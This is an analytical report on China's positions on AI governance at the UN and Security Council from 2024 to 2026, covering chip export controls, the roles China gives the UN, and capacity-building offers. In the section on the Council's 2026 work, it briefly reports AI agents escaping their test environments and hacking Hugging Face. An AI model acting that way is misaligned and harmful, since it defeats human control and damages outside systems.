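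China and the United States disagree about whether a lead in AI is itself a security interest. If military strength depends on computing power, then staying ahead in chips helps a country stay ahead in weapons, and the American position is consistent. But this reasoning has no obvious limit, because almost any advance that makes an economy richer also helps its army. China's milder complaint, about "overstretching", is a fair criticism of that weakness, but its charge that security is a mere pretext is unfair.

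### Who loses access

US controls on advanced chips affect developing countries. In 2023, the US extended its licence requirement to countries including Pakistan, Egypt and Vietnam. The 2025 caps would have gone much further. When the Commerce Department withdrew them, it said they would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", which comes close to officially admitting part of China's case.

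The main concern behind the caps was that chips might reach China through third countries. Ideology does not explain well which countries were capped, since they included Switzerland, Israel and Poland, as well as Greece, which chaired the informal Council meeting that April. Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips would not have counted against the caps, so the rule would hardly have affected a university in a poor country. It mattered most to governments and companies planning large data centres, many of them in the Gulf and South-East Asia.

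Most poor countries are held back in AI more by a lack of power stations, cables and money than by export law, and lifting every American control would not supply these. According to the United Nations transcript, Algeria's foreign minister told the Council in September 2025 that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but only 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. He put the continent's internet coverage at 38 per cent, against a world average above 68 per cent.

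China's claim about supply chains is sound, because export controls override the market by design and companies have had to rebuild production around them. Its inference that this threatens peace is much weaker. The warning from Guterres that Fu cited is not evidence that the division is more dangerous than AI itself. The 2026 argument about incompatible systems is more specific, and countries with separate standards could plausibly find it harder to test each other's systems or investigate an accident together. Still, Washington and Beijing agreed that same month to set up a channel for AI incidents while the chip controls remained, so cooperation on safety does not require free trade in chips.

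### China's own barriers

China also uses export controls. On 3 December 2024, the day after the American package, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and military equipment. Fu condemned decoupling in the Council 16 days later. In April 2025, the same month it spoke against "artificially erecting technological barriers", China began requiring licences to export seven rare earth elements, and magnets containing them, to any country. Ford shut a Chicago plant for a week because it lacked magnets, and Bajaj Auto in India cut production of electric scooters.

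On 9 October 2025, two weeks after Ma spoke, China expanded its export controls to require a Chinese licence for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Officials were to review applications involving the most advanced chips, or AI with potential military uses, case by case. The licence requirement closely resembled the American rules on foreign-made products that China had long condemned. Beijing suspended the October rules for a year under the November truce, along with the ban on the three metals, but kept the April licences.

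China defends its controls as a response to American pressure and says its licences do not amount to a ban. The dates support the first point. The truce also suggests that retaliation may be the only way to bring a stronger country to negotiate. But a control that stops an Indian scooter factory affects more than the United States, and China justified the April licences on grounds of national security and non-proliferation, much as Washington justifies its own. China, too, defines security broadly. When Xi set out his "overall" concept of national security in 2014, he listed eleven fields, including culture, ecology and resources.

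The right to choose AI products has a similar problem. A week before Ma's speech, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Fu later described the right as belonging to states, so a government that keeps out foreign chips could claim to be exercising it. Such an order is harder to reconcile with the "laws of the market", which he mentioned in the same sentence.

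In the General Assembly, China presents its principle as a right to the peaceful use of technology. Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*, said the Assembly had adopted China's resolution on the subject three times. The resolution urges countries to lift "undue" export controls, and Shen called it the common aspiration of the vast majority of developing countries. In the first vote, in December 2021, however, fewer than half of the UN's members supported the text and more than 50 opposed it. Even if every vote in favour had come from a developing country, that would have been well short of a vast majority of the 134 members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN.

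### Russia, Pakistan and other supporters

Russia made the most direct complaint in December 2024, when Nebenzia attacked the United States by name for blacklisting Russian technology companies. One of them was NtechLab, whose facial recognition software, he said, had beaten Google's in a University of Washington competition. He accused the United States of removing competitors and compared this with its conduct in world trade, where it had helped write the rules and then, he said, blocked the World Trade Organization once its dominance faded.

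Russia's example is weaker than China's. Nebenzia did not mention that the European Union had sanctioned NtechLab in 2023 because the Russian authorities used its software to identify and arrest protesters. He also did not mention the invasion of Ukraine, the main reason for the wider Western controls on technology exports to Russia. Fu, who spoke later at the same meeting, did not argue on the Russian companies' behalf.

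Among developing countries on the Council, Pakistan came closest to China's position. In April 2025 its representative said that some were "putting barriers to peaceful uses of technology", but predicted that AI would spread anyway. He said recent developments "from our region" had shown how to build powerful systems with fewer resources, almost certainly referring to the Chinese company DeepSeek. In September Pakistan's defence minister said that AI must not become a tool of "coercion or technological monopoly". Pakistan is a close partner of China and has its own objection to American export controls, because in March 2025 the United States blacklisted Pakistani companies over nuclear and missile work.

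Other governments shared the worry about concentration but did not blame export controls. Ecuador warned in December 2024 against rules that would entrench a divided world order. In September 2025 Somalia's president spoke of "digital colonialism", and Sierra Leone's foreign minister objected to a few countries and private companies holding so much power over everyone else. China, which Fu had called "a major AI Power", is one of those few countries. Lee, the South Korean president, warned of a "silicon curtain", an image very close to Fu's, but he meant the gap between countries that are ready for AI and those that are not, and he did not blame anyone for it.

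## The role China gives the United Nations and the Security Council

China presents the United Nations as the alternative to the small groups it criticizes. In October 2024, Fu said states should develop universally accepted rules "on the basis of broad participation and thorough deliberation". Two months later, according to the UN Security Council's record, he said that a handful of countries should not determine how the world governs AI, and that the UN should coordinate the major questions of its development and security. Xinhua reported that in November 2026 he was still urging support for the UN as the "main channel" for governing technology.

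This position suits China because developing countries hold a large majority of the votes in the General Assembly, while the rules Fu objected to came mostly from groups China does not belong to. Blinken had listed several of them earlier in the December meeting: a Group of Seven code of conduct for AI developers, a treaty between the United States, the European Union and nine other countries, a network of AI safety institutes, and guidelines for armed forces that nearly 60 governments had accepted.

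But China also uses small groups. In the same speech, Fu reported that BRICS, a club of emerging economies that includes China, Russia and India, would set up a study group to work towards its own AI governance framework, norms and standards. China also attended the Paris AI summit of February 2025, which Russia dismissed as a closed format without most developing countries. These actions don't contradict China's wording, since a "main" channel leaves room for others, but they weaken the objection to rule-making by a few.

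The Security Council is an awkward place to argue for universal rule-making because it has few members and some of them hold vetoes. China has been much less consistent about what the Council should do than about what the UN as a whole should do.

### What China asks of the Council

In October 2024, Fu supported gradually including science and technology in the Council's work. In December, he proposed no task for the Council, even though Blinken had just asked it to help "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". Fu addressed his proposals to "the international community" and promised to support "the relevant work of the United Nations".

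At the informal meeting in April 2025, China's representative said the Council and UN missions should use AI "gradually and in light of local conditions", within their mandates and with a firm bottom line on security, according to the United Nations transcript. In the September debate, Ma called the Council's role in advancing AI governance and managing non-traditional security risks "indispensable", according to the United Nations transcript of that debate. He also supported the Council in exploring uses of AI in peacekeeping and peacebuilding.

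"Indispensable" comes from a machine-made transcript and probably overstates what Ma meant. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' own English summary is a safer guide, and it describes the Council as "duty-bound to assist in global AI governance". Both versions give the Council some role, but "indispensable" implies that AI governance cannot work without it, while a duty to assist would let other bodies do most of the work.

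The occasion explains much of the difference between Fu's silence in December and Ma's praise in September. Ma, who was more senior than Fu, was answering Korea's questions about the Council in the UN's 80th anniversary year. He used the anniversary to promote Xi's new Global Governance Initiative, a general plan for reforming international institutions. Zhang had already suggested a role for the Council in 2023.

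The evidence points to a change in China's emphasis, with a somewhat warmer view of AI in peacekeeping, rather than a change of policy. A change of policy would probably have brought a proposal about procedure, as others made. At the informal meeting in April, Afina, the UN disarmament researcher, suggested a yearly Council session on AI. In September, Slovenia's president asked for regular briefings from the Secretary-General, and Poland's president said the Council could lead in developing rules for AI in armed conflict. Ma asked for nothing comparable. When China held the Council's presidency in February 2025, between the two formal AI meetings, it chose multilateralism and the reform of global governance as the theme of its main event.

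Even on peacekeeping, China could support "exploring" AI tools in general and still oppose them in the mandate of a particular mission. In April it had insisted that AI respect each country's sovereignty and local laws. In the September debate, Denmark described how models could process data from satellites, drones and sensors, track troops, vehicles and artillery, and send automatic alerts to UN staff, who now rely on manual reports. Such a system would watch the host country's army as well as its rebels, and a government that has agreed to peacekeepers may not have agreed to this.

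### Russia and the United States

| Government | The UN as a whole | The Security Council |
|---|---|---|
| China | Main channel for AI governance, with rules that all states help make | A supporting role, including AI in peacekeeping and action on misuse by terrorists |
| Russia | A coordinating role, with states in the lead | The wrong forum |
| United States, December 2024 | Support for UN agreements, alongside agreements among partners | Help set and eventually enforce norms |
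| United States, 2025 and 2026 | No centralised control or drift towards global governance | Dialogue, and AI as a tool for peacekeeping |

Russia agrees with China about the UN's role in AI but not about the Council's. In December 2024 Russia's ambassador, Nebenzia, said that AI was a global issue and that it would be wrong to limit its discussion to the Council. He pointed out that the UN's Summit of the Future, held that September, had outlined which bodies would deal with AI, and the Council was not among them. In 2025 Russia's representatives added that the Council lacked the expertise, that Western states were overrepresented on it, and that other forums already dealt with cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. Russia also opposed AI in peacekeeping. It argued in April that missions in trouble needed better relations with their host countries, and that software that blocked "unflattering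 messages" about the UN would not help.

The argument that the Council has only fifteen members is awkward for China, because it follows from China's own premise that a few countries must not write the rules for everyone. The best answer is that the Council can deal with dangers to peace without writing general rules for AI. Guyana's foreign minister gave an example in the September debate, saying that parties had used AI to get around UN sanctions. The Council imposes those sanctions, so it can hardly leave their evasion to another body. The same reasoning supports Ma's request that the Council address misuse by terrorists and criminal networks.

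Blinken's proposal went much further than anything China has supported. Considering it seriously would have raised the question of whether China would accept binding AI norms that the Council could enforce against states, mainly through sanctions and, in rare cases, by authorising force. Fu did not take it up. He could instead argue about who wrote the rules, since the United States was drafting many of them with its partners. The dispute was limited, since each country had joined the consensus on the other's AI resolution in the General Assembly that year.

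In September 2025, Kratsios, speaking for the United States, told the Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI governance. China and the United States had already disagreed about which countries should write global rules, and now they also disagreed about whether an international body should govern AI at all. China could present itself as the UN's defender without taking on any new obligation, and it no longer had to answer an American proposal for enforcement.

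China and the United States also differed over the new UN bodies on AI. The day after the debate, Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, called the decision to create the yearly dialogue on AI governance and the scientific panel "a significant step forward". In February 2026, China voted in the General Assembly to appoint the panel's members, and the United States voted against.

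The United States was still willing to cooperate with other countries on AI. In the same speech in which he rejected central control, Kratsios offered allies and trading partners American technology for their own AI systems. In April 2025 an American diplomat had encouraged UN peacekeepers to use technology for early warning and the protection of civilians, a position closer to China's than to Russia's. The incident channel that the two governments agreed in September 2026 is also international cooperation, but it involves no UN body.

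### What China offers developing countries

China supports its case for the UN with offers of AI capacity-building, meaning help with infrastructure, training, data and skills. Fu justified this help on security grounds in October 2024, telling the Council that countries long excluded from technological progress can become "weak links in global security". The main offers are a General Assembly resolution, a group of countries that meets to promote it, a training pledge and a new international organisation.

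The General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311 in July 2024. It is not binding, and it had an unusually friendly reception. In December 2024 Blinken, Britain, Guyana and Malta mentioned it approvingly in the Council, and Russia said it had helped draft the text. Pakistan's defence minister later called it a "landmark achievement" and the first multilaterally agreed blueprint for AI capacity-building.

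Of China's AI efforts at the UN, the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China leads with Zambia, has the clearest record. In May 2026 Fu told the Group's members that it had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, and that the workshops had brought together nearly 200 representatives of member states. A fourth workshop, for Africa and the Asia-Pacific, was due in Zhejiang at the end of that month, co-hosted by the UN's economic and social affairs department. According to Fudan University, more than 120 people from over 50 countries and international organisations attended a meeting of the Group that Fu addressed.

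Those nearly 200 participants are separate from the 200 programmes that Ma promised in September 2025. The promise covers the digital economy as well as AI, so some programmes may have little to do with AI. In the UN's transcript, Ma gave no date or budget for them, and Fu did not say in May 2026 how many had taken place. A programme could be anything from a short seminar to a long course. Britain made a claim that is easier to check when it told the Council in December 2024 that it had given £58 million for AI research in six African countries.

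The proposed global AI cooperation organisation is China's most ambitious offer and the hardest to assess. Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and Ma told the Council about it two months later. In May 2026 Fu named three Chinese AI plans to the Group of Friends, and the organisation was not among them. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which returned to Shanghai in 2026 according to a speech on Fudan University's website (2026), would have been a natural place to launch it. The organisation's rules will matter more than its launch. It could carry out work that the UN has agreed on if it were open to all states, but it would be hard to reconcile with the UN as the main channel if the host chose the projects and paid for most of them.

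Critics see all this as a way to gain influence and to spread a model of AI under state control. China's statements partly support this view. Fu told the Group of Friends that its work had let participants "witness firsthand the dynamic momentum of AI development", which sounds partly like trade promotion. In April 2025 China opposed the use of AI to interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order", a phrase that a government could use against foreign propaganda or against its own critics. Fu also stressed in December 2024 that the UN is an *intergovernmental* organisation, whereas Malta, Switzerland and France wanted companies, researchers and civil society to help govern AI.

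One reply is that poorer countries asked for this help. In December 2024 Algeria called for targeted training programmes, Mozambique called for technology transfer, and Guyana looked forward to a global fund for AI. They addressed these requests to everyone, and China responded to a real demand. China is also not the only country whose help serves its own interests. Kratsios described a programme to export "full-stack" American AI packages, which would also tie buyers to one country's technology. As for state control, Ma welcomed the UN dialogue at a meeting open to non-governmental participants, so China does not reject such meetings outright.

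Both sides have a point, because a country can want help that also increases the giver's influence. China's aims would be clearer from the content of the courses than from the speeches. It matters whether the courses teach officials to test and regulate AI systems or mostly to buy and use Chinese ones, and whether they cover surveillance and censorship. So far, the programme's small scale is a reason to doubt the larger fears. Three workshops had nearly 200 participants in total, or about 65 each, which is modest for one of the leading countries in AI.

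### The Council's work in 2026

Before the Korean debate, Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) noted that the Council had only recently begun to explore the links between AI and international security. A year later, the Council returned to the subject several times in one month, including in an informal dialogue on 2 September 2026. Such dialogues are usually private and have no verbatim record, so China's part in this one is hard to establish.

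On 11 September 2026 the Council marked 25 years since the attacks on the United States with a meeting on terrorism, where briefers were to discuss how militants use AI and drones. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks about new wording on technology. This was close to what Ma had requested a year earlier. It is also the kind of AI work that China can most easily accept, because the Council has dealt with terrorism for decades.

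France's meeting on 23 September was about the most advanced AI systems. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the first Council meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for peace. Russia's objection about the Council's mandate is harder to defend against that argument than when the Council is holding a general debate on AI.

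The four briefers were Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Zhang (2026) had reported in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* that DeepSeek and Moonshot were also expected to speak, and quoted Chinese experts who saw this as a sign of the companies' growing role. China's state news agency did not name either company among the briefers afterwards. Without them, the Council did not hear from a developer about how China's most advanced models are tested and controlled.

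Several of the briefers' proposals would require governments to do more than express general support for the UN. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring what advanced systems can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with ways for states to evaluate and verify the most advanced systems. Verification would be hardest for both China and the United States, because outsiders would have to learn something about models that both governments treat as strategic assets.

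In their replies at the UN Security Council, governments mostly kept to their earlier positions. France's foreign minister wanted states to write rules together within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI. Fu called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. Kratsios said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls, with any international talks based on consensus among governments. China was therefore closer to France than to Russia on UN rules, although its response to France's mechanism would show how much authority it wants the UN to have.

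At the debate on conflict and technology on 24 November 2025, Fu offered to work with all parties on a "fair and equitable" system for governing technology. Xinhua reported no request from him to the Council, and he had made none in December 2024.
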